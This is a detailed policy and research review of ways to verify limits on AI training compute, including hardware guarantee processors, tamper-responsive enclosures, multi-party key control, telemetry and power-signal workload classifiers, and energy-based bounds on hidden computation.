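The largest known training run over a slow network, by number of weights, used a model with 107 billion, according to 0G's *DiLoCoX 107B decentralized AI training*. The run demonstrated a training framework and did not lead to a released model. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* also reports distributed training of a model with roughly 100 billion weights. Covenant-72B is smaller, but anyone can download the finished model.

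The number of weights is an imperfect guide to training computation, which also depends on the amount of training data. By the 6PD formula, a 72-billion-weight model reaches 10²⁴ FLOP after training on 2.3 trillion tokens, and a 107-billion-weight model does so after 1.6 trillion. Crossing 10²⁵ FLOP would take ten times as much data for either model.

Pods would still impose one real constraint, on model size. In most of these runs every participant holds a full copy of the model, so, as Macrocosmos points out, the participant with the least memory limits how large the model can be. Each participant in the Covenant run needed eight B200 GPUs, which together cost about $50 an hour. Small pods would therefore rule out training very large models this way. Some of the newer methods Epoch AI lists split the model itself between sites, which would weaken that constraint.

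Ansari rates link limits built into the chip as speculative, and cluster-size limits enforced by outside equipment as near-term. Nobody has published an analysis of what link speed would prevent frontier training and still allow ordinary scientific computing. Link limits now look more likely to make secret training slower and more expensive than to prevent it, given how far the 2026 runs got on slow connections. They may be more useful in combination with other controls. Scher and Thiergart consider using firmware updates, better chip security and operating licences together to make existing chips useful only for inference.

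### Counting operations

A training threshold requires a count of operations, but licences based on clock cycles and limits on links don't provide one. Ansari compares three ways to count operations on the chip.

The cheapest way to count a chip's activity is to adapt the performance counters that the H100 already has for operations, memory accesses and link traffic. Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and they work only if the chip's owner cooperates. A second option is to use Petrie's security blocks, since each already keeps an allowance. The blocks are hard to disable all at once, but each is exposed on the chip's surface. The third option is to do all the counting in one protected processor, which is easier to shield but creates a single point of failure.

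Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have it.

### A guarantee processor on the data path

The protected processor is part of a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set two requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the device. Decision-makers should also be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

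Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed the idea for the British research agency ARIA in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. In their design, a sealed enclosure contains the accelerator, its memory and a guarantee processor, a separate chip that monitors the accelerator's inputs and outputs and applies the agreed rules. The processor's design would be public so that rival states could inspect it. The processor could report on the accelerator's work without revealing the details, for example by certifying that a model took less than a given number of FLOP, and could block work that breaks a rule.

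In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a component called an interlock, which the guarantee processor controls. The verifier then does not have to trust the accelerator's internal workings, and the chipmaker does not have to disclose them.

Petrie and Aarne favour putting an interlock on the network card, which already handles traffic between servers at up to 800 gigabits per second. Data-centre companies can replace the card without redesigning the accelerator, and Amazon already builds its own cards partly for security. But the card does not handle traffic that stays inside the server, such as data moving between a chip and its own memory. To check that data, the card would have to read the accelerator's memory directly, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify the readings.

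### How the processor would enforce a computation cap

Suppose the rule is that no model may take more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and that two sealed racks, A and B, train one together. If each rack simply added incoming totals to its own, it would count some work twice. Petrie and Aarne's solution is for every interlock to keep a log with a separate entry for each source:

1. The owner switches the accelerators off and on again, to clear any earlier work from memory.
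2. Each interlock gives itself a new identity and sets its own count to zero.
3. Whenever an interlock sends data, it attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sources it lacks. If it already has a source, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The table follows an exchange between the racks, in units of 10²³ FLOP. The last column shows what a single running total would give.

| Event | Log at A | Log at B | Running total |
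|---|---|---|---|
| A computes 4 | A 4 | None | 4 |
| A sends data to B, which computes 3 | A 4 | A 4, B 3 | 7 |
| B returns its results to A | A 4, B 3 | A 4, B 3 | 11 |
| A computes 1 more | A 5, B 3 | A 4, B 3 | 12 |

The running total passes the cap of 10 at the third event because A's four units are counted twice. The log gives the correct sum of 8, so A may continue. When the sum reaches 10, the guarantee processor halts the work. The log is small enough to send with the data, since a million sources take about 30 megabytes.

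A prover might try to split a long run into several short ones by saving the weights at the end of each run and loading them into the next as ordinary data. The interlock would therefore have to restrict any large amount of data from outside. It could accept the data only after an auditor had vouched for it by signing its hash, or only after a waiting period. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a wait of three months between runs, a prover who wanted to reach 10²⁷ FLOP would need ten runs and nine waits, or 27 months of waiting alone.

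The calculation is only as accurate as the counts it uses. An interlock can detect data passing through it, but it has to use performance counters, the program or the power draw to infer how many operations the accelerator performed. The guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the accelerator's calculations as a check. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to match the speed of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip.

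The log also does not match the quantity defined in EU law. Recomputation inflates the logged amount, and the log can miss synthetic data that one chip generated and discarded before sending anything to the others.

### Firmware, add-on and integrated versions

| Version | What changes | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | New code for processors already on the accelerator | Under a year for a licence check, 2–4 years for fuller guarantees | Hard for outsiders to audit, with little protection from physical attack |
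| Add-on | A new network card or plug-in device, and an enclosure | 2–4 years | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
| Integrated | A guarantee processor on the accelerator's own chip or board | 3.7–7.9 years | Needs the chipmaker's help and misses existing chips |

The estimates of two to four years assume that integration with current hardware will be straightforward. Petrie and Aarne describe a third-party project for the add-on version that would cost $10 million to $100 million. The figure for integrated hardware includes one to four years to change all the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to lose their value for frontier development. If chipmakers started today, that process would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034.

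Even these dates may be optimistic if the ceiling is low, because chips too old for frontier work can still contribute to a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that existing chips will operate for years with few or no guarantees, so the verifier will depend on inspections and other outside checks in the meantime.

Nobody has measured what FlexHEG would cost to run. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would typically accept a cost increase of 1–2%, rising to 5% to satisfy regulation and 20% with strong political support. They calculate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, though dedicated circuits might reduce that. Ansari points out that it is still unclear from published work how much the accelerator slows down when everything has to pass through another processor.

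### Enclosures

A guarantee processor is of little use if the owner can open the box and disconnect it. Two kinds of enclosure address this, and they suit different rules.

A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see later that someone opened it. This is enough to verify claims about past work, provided that inspectors can visit and the prover fears discovery. Petrie and Aarne propose adapting the seals and cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material, and estimate that a deployable version would take one to three years. Some Cold War seals have turned out to be breakable, but opening a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed would be much harder than opening one.

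Enforcing a promise about future work takes more than evidence of tampering, because a state that has decided to leave a treaty will not care whether its tampering shows. A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts at once, for example when a break changes the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in its walls. Erasing the cryptographic keys protects secrets and prevents false reports, but the accelerator could still compute. To enforce a rule on future use, the response has to disable the accelerator, for instance by permanently altering thousands of tiny fuses on the chip. The sensors also need a battery so that cutting the power does not switch them off.

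Such enclosures already exist for smaller devices. IBM and Private Machines sell four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for hardware that protects cryptographic keys. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably compromise even the best current enclosures, but they cannot say how much that would cost per device.

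AI accelerators are harder to seal because a B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to leave through air or liquid that crosses the barrier. They also break down, and *Agora* cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days during the training of the largest Llama 3 model, mostly from faults in GPUs or their memory. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one around each chip, but someone will need to open it more often for repairs, and each repair is a chance to tamper. Spare accelerators inside the enclosure would reduce how often it has to be opened. False alarms matter more in the responsive version because a mistaken reaction could destroy working hardware.

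Published prototypes fall well short of the full design. The FlexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention in April 2025 takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the accelerator, so it cannot control the data path. A year later, Ansari put FlexHEG in a category for mechanisms with no working prototypes. The developers had hoped for deployment at scale by 2027, in time for the largest new data centres, but that date now looks out of reach.

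### Who holds the keys

All these designs give someone power over computers that belong to someone else. The blog struct (2024) compares them to digital rights management, the technical locks on films and music, which also have to work even though the owner may want to break them. The larger objection is political. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to let a single authority disable their chips remotely, since that authority could use the threat as leverage in any dispute. China reacted to the H20, as described earlier, before anyone had built such a feature.

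The usual solution is to require several parties to approve any rule change. Petrie and Aarne describe a *k*-of-*n* scheme in which *n* parties hold signing keys and the guarantee processor accepts a new rule only when it has valid signatures from *k* of them. No state can then change the rules alone, and a spy who steals one key gains little.

Requiring several parties to approve a decision protects against a harmful rule better than against a shutdown. If *k* of *n* parties must approve, then *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block approval by refusing to sign. With nine parties and a two-thirds requirement, six must approve and four can block. If they block a new rule, the old one stays in force, but if they block the renewal of an operating licence, the chip turns off. If all nine had to sign every licence, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips, which is the abuse the system was meant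 to prevent. Petrie and Aarne would allow different thresholds for different decisions, and the risk of a shutdown is a reason to set a lower threshold for routine licences than for new rules.

Another safeguard is a minimum level of performance that nobody can revoke, so that states could be sure of keeping some computing power whatever the signatories did. The minimum has to be low enough that the limits still work, and the 1% fallback shows that such a level is hard to set when a state owns many chips. A security flaw in the guaranteed minimum would also be hard to fix, since no outside party could force owners to install a patch.

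Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response physically independent of the guarantee processor, so that nobody could destroy chips by sending a command.

Licence length involves a similar compromise. Long licences protect owners from a sudden cut-off or a lost connection, but they delay the enforcement of new rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest, for example, that the guarantee processor might require an update every three months. In that time, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 3×10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU threshold.

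Ansari classifies multi-party control of training runs as speculative and knows of no prototype. The proposals do not yet specify who would choose the signatories, how the signatories would store their keys, or what a chip should do when a signatory fails to respond.

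## Recognising hidden training from telemetry and electrical signals

A verifier can also leave the chips unmodified and infer from measurements whether they are training a model, running one or doing other work. This is called workload classification. The measurements can come from telemetry, meaning readings a chip takes of itself, or from an instrument clamped to its power supply. Neither gives the verifier the prover's code, weights or data. In 2026 several groups tested how well this works, most of them against operators who disguise their training.

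### Why training leaves a trace

In each training step, the chip makes a prediction (the forward pass), works out how to correct each weight (the backward pass) and then changes the weights (the optimiser update). Inference needs only the forward pass. As in the 6PD formula, the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a text takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as reading it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a prover can shift the extra energy this uses but cannot eliminate it and still train the model.

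To recognise training, a verifier has to look at how a chip's signals change over time. High energy use alone doesn't show that a chip is training a model, because running the model on three times as much text takes the same amount of arithmetic. A snapshot of the chip's activity isn't enough either. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training.

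In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the optimiser update, which recurs throughout training, was the most distinctive feature of training on a single chip. The speed of the chip's memory probably limits this phase, so the arithmetic units have less to do and the current briefly dips.

During training, a cluster's power draw also follows a regular cycle, because its chips compute together and then draw less power while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the length of this cycle as about one second. Inference on a busy server has no such regular cycle, because the mix of users' requests keeps changing.

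### Classifiers and signature checks

The verifier can use these patterns to build a classifier. It collects labelled recordings of training, inference and other work, fits a statistical model that separates them, and applies the model to recordings from the prover's chips. Scher and Thiergart suspected in 2024 that many tests of this kind would be easy to fool, with a slowdown that a state could tolerate.

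They proposed a stricter test for when inspectors can temporarily access the code. The inspectors record a chip's power draw while confirming that it is doing approved work. After that, they monitor only the power draw and investigate if it departs from the recording. Kimpson, whose study is described below, calls this a signature check.

A classifier tests whether the signal resembles training, while a signature check tests whether it resembles the work the prover declared. To fool a signature check, a prover has to make training look like the declared job, which should be harder than making it look like something other than training. The verifier needs no examples of cheating, but it does need a complete declaration and trustworthy recordings of everything in it. Baker and colleagues propose making the recordings on the verifier's own hardware, which keeps the prover from interfering with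 them but works only if the signatures carry over from one chip to another.

### A classifier that uses the chip's own counters

Nvidia's GPUs already report power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and similar quantities. Rahman and Tajdari read nine such counters once a second, which does not measurably slow the chip. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and the rest were other work such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

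The classifier judged 30-second stretches of data and was right 98.2% of the time about whether the chip was training. It caught 98.9% of the stretches that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those that didn't. A chip that never trains produces 2,880 such stretches a day, so at that false-positive rate a verifier would get about 88 false flags from it daily, too many for a usable monitor to raise an alarm at each one.

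The method worked well on new hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted the classifier to eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99% of the time.

They then spent five rounds alternately devising disguises and refitting the classifier to catch them. A classifier that had seen only undisguised work missed one of the 20 families of disguise completely. Once the classifier had seen examples of a family, it caught that family every time. The more realistic test is a disguise it has never seen, so they left out each family in turn:

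| Disguises left out of the fitting | Training detected |
|---|---|
| Designed without access to the classifier, average | 95.2% |
| All, including those designed with access, average | 92.2% |
| Spread over several GPUs | 99.6–100% |
| Hardest family, designed with access | 42.6% |

Disguises designed with access to the classifier's inner workings initially evaded it up to 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari regard such access as a disaster scenario, in which a developer has infiltrated the regulator. But under a treaty it could be normal, because a state may refuse to accept a monitoring program it can't inspect.

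The results also depend on the counter readings being genuine. A cloud company can read the counters on its own machines to see what a customer is doing, but a prover who runs the data centre could replace the readings with invented or old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for a protected path for reading the counters, signatures on the readings and attestation of the monitoring software. All three depend on the roots of trust discussed earlier and share their weakness against physical attack.

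Measuring power outside the GPU can provide a partial check. Rahman and Tajdari put an ordinary smart plug on a desktop machine and compared its readings with the GPU's own power counter. In normal AI and scientific work, the machine drew 68–80 watts more than the GPU reported. Some disguises raised that difference to 180–230 watts because they made the host processor work hard, which the GPU's counters cannot show.

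### A classifier that uses the supply current

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, the successor to the H100, instead of using the counters. They made 930 five-second recordings at about ten million samples per second. The recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip.

Their classifier first decides whether a workload is AI, then whether it is training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on AI models it had not been trained on, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy was still about 95% with a slower probe taking 38,000 samples per second, because almost all the useful signal lies at low frequencies.

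Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. They tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it on data that included examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, and between 48% and 88% (a 95% interval) for the fourth. They then added a rule that detects the brief dip during the optimiser update, which raised detection to at least 98%.

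That last figure is less reassuring than it appears, because Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule after seeing which disguise escaped detection. The rule also added some false alarms on recordings they had not used to set it. However, the disguises reduced training speed by 28–69% on the four models for which they report the slowdown.

### How a signature check turns current into alarms

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a signature check with a similar probe on one H200. The 62 runs came to 23.4 hours of recordings, all the AI work using a model with only 168 million weights. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The check works as follows:

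1. **Window.** Software cuts the recording into windows of five seconds and summarises each in 25 numbers that describe the shape of the signal but not its overall strength.
2. **Score.** A statistical model fitted only to declared work gives each window a score. It splits the data at random again and again, and a window that ends up alone after few splits is unusual and gets a high score.
3. **Threshold.** Kimpson scored separate recordings of declared work and set the threshold at the value that 5% of their windows exceeded. The monitor flags any window above it.
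4. **False-positive rate.** On a later test of declared work, the monitor flagged 0.6% of the windows in which the chip was writing answers and 0.1% of the idle ones.
5. **Alarm rule.** An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows are flagged, and ends after five unflagged windows in a row.

Requiring at least three flags in five windows before raising an alarm filters out isolated errors. If each window had an independent 5% chance of a false flag, this would happen by chance only 0.12% of the time. The real benefit is smaller because a new window starts every second and overlaps the previous one by four seconds, so false flags tend to cluster. The overlap also lets the monitor react in less than the length of a full window.

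The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise it had not been shown. Kimpson then ran it continuously over a day of recordings that contained training hidden among declared inference. It detected all 188 complete training episodes, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and Kimpson counted these as detections only where the check rarely flagged the gaps between episodes. For the other 141, the median delay was 3 seconds.

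The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm occurred during that idle time. The monitor raised no alarms during the less than half an hour of declared inference, but a test this short cannot rule out a true rate of about six false alarms an hour. A data centre full of busy chips would need a much longer trial.

The margin between declared work and the best-disguised training was also thin. With the threshold at 0.629, that training run's lowest score was 0.658, and a few windows of declared work scored higher.

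An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, although the classifier Kimpson ran for comparison raised no alarm. Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

### Loud and silent failures

The weak point of a signature check is its recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference. Some of these recordings are used to fit the model and others to set the threshold. If the reference is wrong, the check can raise false alarms on declared work or silently miss hidden training.

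| Fault in the reference | Effect on detection | Effect on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts contain only the writing of answers | Flags training, but most episodes begin during an existing alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Idle is missing from the fit but present in the threshold recordings | Misses all 188 episodes | No alarms | Silent |
| Training makes up 5% of the threshold recordings | Misses the best-disguised run completely | Fewer flags than before | Silent |
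| Training makes up 7% of the fit | Misses one kind of undisguised training completely | Fewer flags than before | Silent |

A loud failure is a nuisance, but the verifier can tell that something is wrong and record the missing work. The silent failure in the second row could come from an honest mistake. The model's training data included no idle chips, so idle windows get high scores. The threshold must let 95% of the threshold recordings through, so these high scores raise it from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training scores below 0.786, so it passes too.

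A verifier can check for silent failures by running known training and seeing whether the monitor flags it, a test called a positive control. When the idle recordings were missing, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of the known training, so a single control run would have exposed the fault.

Control tests don't expose every fault. When training made up 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor missed the best-disguised run but still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. A verifier who tested it with ordinary training would have concluded that it worked. When the recordings used to fit the monitor included training, the test result depended on which kind of training the verifier tried. The monitor missed a full fine-tuning run but caught every window of a lighter kind of fine-tuning that changes fewer weights.

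Positive controls therefore have to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training would, so the verifier still needs some idea of the likely disguises. Kimpson also recommends spreading the reference recordings over several days and having inspectors witness them, so that the prover can't train during them. A small reference recorded on one day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

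Classifiers can also miss hidden training or mistake other work for it. Kimpson refitted Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers on their published recordings and applied them to the new data. The version fitted to disguises caught all three runs Kimpson tried it on, but it also flagged every window of declared prompt-reading as training. The version fitted without disguises flagged only 2.4% of the prompt-reading, but missed one disguised run completely. The two laboratories used different equipment settings, which may explain part of this, but the results are still a reason not to fit a classifier in one place and rely on it in another.

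### One meter for a whole facility

A probe on every GPU would be a lot of equipment to install and guard. Kimpson and colleagues examined whether a single meter on a data centre's power supply could detect the one-second training cycle. They used simulated power data because facility measurements are proprietary.

The training cycle speeds up and slows down during a real run, so a test for a fixed frequency fails. The method splits the record into 16-second frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score, which is the total strength along the path minus a penalty for every jump in frequency. Training produces a strong line whose frequency drifts slowly, while inference produces scattered noise.

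With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Only one of eight kinds of disguise seriously weakened detection, and its most effective form hid training in 73% of five-minute windows.

A long run gives the verifier many more windows. To combine them, Kimpson and colleagues compare each window with 5,000 simulated windows that contain no large training run. If *p* is roughly the share of those that score at least as high, the window's evidence is

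*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

The test multiplies these values as the windows arrive and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window that looks more like training than 99% of honest ones has *p* = 0.01 and multiplies the product by 5, so five in a row are enough. A typical window with *p* = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. If honest windows are independent of each other, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1%, however long the verifier watches.

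After 24 hours, this test had caught 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise. Watching for longer would catch few of the other 13%, because for nearly all of them the evidence does not grow on average. In an experiment with a very small language model, training the model equally well under the disguise took 93% more computation. If that held at scale, a hundred H100s that could reach the draft treaty's ceiling in 117 days would need about 226 days to produce the same model. That delay would be a serious problem for a company, but a patient government might accept it.

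Kimpson and colleagues based their simulation of training on published measurements, but they had to construct the simulation of inference themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. Any other work with a regular cycle of about a second, including some bulk inference, would also trigger the detector. Equipment that data centres install to smooth their demand on the grid could weaken the signal, in which case the verifier would need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

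### Probes for an untrusted machine

A verifier may have neither trustworthy counters nor a probe on the cable. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) considers the case where the prover controls both the host and the GPU's firmware. The verifier sends the GPU a task and times the answer, which comes late if the chip is busy with something else.

Three of their four tasks test the chip's arithmetic: puzzles that it can solve only by trial and error, chains of calculations in which each step needs the result of the last, and multiplications of large matrices. The fourth tests its memory:

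1. The verifier fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data, 60 gigabytes in the test on an H100.
2. At an unpredictable moment, it sends a new random number and asks for a hash that depends on both the number and the stored data.
3. It checks the hash and how long the answer took.

If the prover has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link. On the H100 this took over 350 milliseconds longer, which made it easy to tell whether the data had been moved. Running a model with 72 billion weights forced part of the data out of the GPU's memory and caused a visible delay.

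Monfared and colleagues found that the arithmetic tasks raised power use and slowed legitimate work. The memory test hardly slowed the chip, but it occupied three-quarters of an 80-gigabyte H100's memory. It is therefore better suited to confirming that a chip is idle or lightly used than to monitoring one in full use.

The competing work in these experiments was language model inference, so the results show that the probes can detect a busy chip, but not that they can tell training from inference. Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds and measured no false-positive or false-negative rates. They describe the probes as indicators that could support other evidence.

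### From one machine to a frontier cluster

All the measurements on real hardware come from single machines. Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU, as did Kimpson, while Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight, training models of up to 70 billion weights. A large cluster might be easier to monitor because its chips have to coordinate, which is consistent with the high detection rates for disguises spread over several GPUs. Nobody has published a test on a large cluster with an external meter.

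The declared work in Kimpson's experiment was also unusually simple. A company that serves dozens of models to millions of users would have to declare far more, and inspectors would have to record all of it. Kimpson did not test how the resources needed or the accuracy change as the declaration grows.

The studies also tested a limited range of disguises. Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the detector and left out the type that had most reduced detection in the two classifier studies, so the near-perfect detection rate doesn't show that signature checks have solved the problem that classifiers struggled with. Rahman and Tajdari did test disguises designed against their classifier, but wrote them all in a standard AI programming framework. They did not try custom low-level code, which a state could afford to write and which would give a prover finer control over the chip's moment-to-moment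 activity.

Ansari points out that workload classification depends on training and inference having different signatures, which may become more alike as methods change. A signature check would be less affected because it compares a chip's work only with what the prover declared.

Even a perfect training detector could not show on its own whether a prover had broken a limit on training computation, because many rules permit fine-tuning or small training runs. A verifier who finds training still has to establish which run it belongs to and how much computation that run used.

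## How much hidden computation a power meter can rule out

Baker and colleagues propose "compute accounting" to establish how much computation ran. The verifier measures the chips' power draw, estimates how much work that power could have supported, and checks that the declared work accounts for nearly all of the total. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues used measurements from an A100 to work out how much undeclared work could pass such a check. They concluded that a power reading alone limits hidden computation only weakly.

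### From energy to operations

A chip spends energy on operations, and it also draws some power when it computes nothing. This overhead includes leakage current and cooling. For a single kind of work:

energy = cost per operation × number of operations + overhead

Even after subtracting overhead, the verifier cannot calculate the number of operations from the total energy, because the energy per operation varies. Circuits use energy mainly when bits switch between 0 and 1, so the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values in the calculation, where the chip stores the data, and the supply voltage. The prover controls all of these, and the verifier cannot infer them from the total energy. If the chip uses 100 joules on operations, it could have done 50 trillion at 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each or 100 trillion at 1 picojoule each. A more accurate meter would not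 help, and Kimpson and colleagues already assume a perfect one.

*Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that an A100's power draw on the same matrix multiplication varied by up to 67% when only the numbers in the matrices changed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) adds that the chip also ran about 4% slower in the high-power case. Each operation therefore took roughly 1.7 times as much energy as in the low-power case.

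### Two caps on hidden work

Suppose the verifier knows that the declared work really ran. Any hidden work adds a third term to the total:

energy = declared cost × declared operations + hidden cost × hidden operations + overhead

To avoid accusing an honest prover, the verifier has to accept any total that the declared work could explain, even at its highest cost per operation and with the highest overhead. If the declared work actually took less energy, the difference could have powered something else. This gives the first cap, the energy budget:

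hidden operations ≤ (range of declared cost × declared operations + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest hidden cost

The power meter's cap on hidden computation rises with the amount of declared work, because every declared operation adds some uncertainty. Machine time sets a second cap, which falls as declared work increases. A chip that needs 40% of the period for its declared work has at most 60% left for anything else.

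Kimpson and colleagues combine the caps in a single number, β. It is the largest hidden computation that the verifier cannot exclude, as a share of what the chip could do in the same period in its declared number format. If declared work takes up a share *h* of that capacity, then

β(*h*) = the smaller of *s* × *h* + *b* and γ × (1 − *h*)

- *s* is the range of declared cost divided by the lowest hidden cost.
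- *b* is the overhead range in watts, divided by the lowest hidden cost times the chip's speed in the declared format.
- γ is the chip's speed in the hidden format divided by its speed in the declared format.

The energy cap on β rises with *h* and the time cap falls, so β is largest where they cross, at *h* = (γ − *b*) ÷ (*s* + γ). The energy cap is the tighter limit when the declared work is below that value, and the time cap is tighter above it.

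### The numbers for an A100

The researchers measured the energy per operation of declared work by running one matrix multiplication in 60 combinations of number format, data location and values. Across all formats, the energy ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation. The format alone changed it by a factor of 13.5, the values by 1.88 and the data location by only 1.04. For the main calculation, the researchers assume the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, which narrows the range to 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

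The overhead range comes from 25 readings of the chip with no declared work running. The chip drew 62.9 watts when cold and up to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Widening the range by 5% at each end for measurement error made it 41.2 watts wide.

Measuring the energy used by each hidden operation required a different experiment, because dividing total energy by total operations would include overhead that the chip draws anyway. The researchers kept the declared work and the ten-second period fixed, added varying amounts of extra work, and measured how quickly energy use rose with the added work. Extra work in 8-bit integers used the least energy, at least 0.51 picojoules per operation.

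An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers, so γ is 2. The other inputs are:

*s* = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14

*b* = 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312) = 0.26

(The trillions cancel in the second line, since a trillion operations at one picojoule each use one joule.)

| Declared use | Energy cap | Time cap | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
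| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case is a β of 1.16, when declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. β can exceed one because it measures hidden work against the chip's 16-bit capacity, while the hidden work may use a format that runs twice as fast. Running at double speed for the remaining 58% of the time gives 1.16 times the 16-bit capacity, or about 361 trillion hidden operations per second.

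If the hidden work also had to use 16-bit numbers, the worst case would fall to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for frontier training, because they do not consider 8-bit integers a viable format for it. The assumption may be less safe on newer chips, which also offer fast 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

### What a real run achieved

The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound. It combines the values of declared work, overhead and hidden work that most favour the prover, and nobody has shown that all three can occur in one run. It also uses the chip's published peak speeds. With the speeds the researchers' own programs reached, the bound would be 0.91.

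An experiment tested how much hidden computation a prover could actually run undetected. It compared pairs of runs with the same declared work and nearly the same total energy, where one run in each pair also did undeclared work. The verifier's test accepted any total up to three standard deviations above the average for honest runs. The largest hidden load that passed used 41% of the chip's capacity, with declared use at 21.6%. The formula gives an upper bound of 72% for that level of declared use.

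The true worst case for this set-up therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is serious for a ceiling as low as the draft treaty's. If that share held across 1,000 A100s, they could perform 10²⁴ hidden operations in about 90 days.

### What narrows the bound

A verifier can reduce β by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the hidden work. Each row below keeps the restrictions from the rows above it. The last column assumes that the single-chip result scales up unchanged and that the chips always run at the worst-case level of declared use.

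| Added restriction | What changes | β | Time for 1,000 A100s to do 10²⁴ hidden operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared number format confirmed | Starting point | 1.16 | 32 days |
| Operating conditions observed and declared work re-executed | Range of declared cost falls from 1.09 to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 | 109 days |
| Hidden work costs as much as a measured piece of a language model | Lowest hidden cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 | 522 days |
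| Chip stays in use throughout | Overhead range falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 | 629 days |

Re-execution helps because the verifier can run the declared work on its own chips and measure the energy it uses. Some uncertainty remains because the two sides' chips are not identical. Three more A100s of the same model matched the first to within 2–3%, and Kimpson and colleagues allowed 0.05 picojoules for the difference. They did not measure the gap between different kinds of hardware. If that gap were 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

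The verifier must also know the clock speed at which the prover ran the work, because a chip raises its voltage to run faster and the energy per operation grows with the square of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that differences in clock speed could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. Without the clock speed, re-execution leaves β at about 1, hardly better than the starting point. A verifier could in principle get the speed from attested readings, a rule that fixes the clock speed, or an antenna beside the rack, but none of these methods is ready to deploy.

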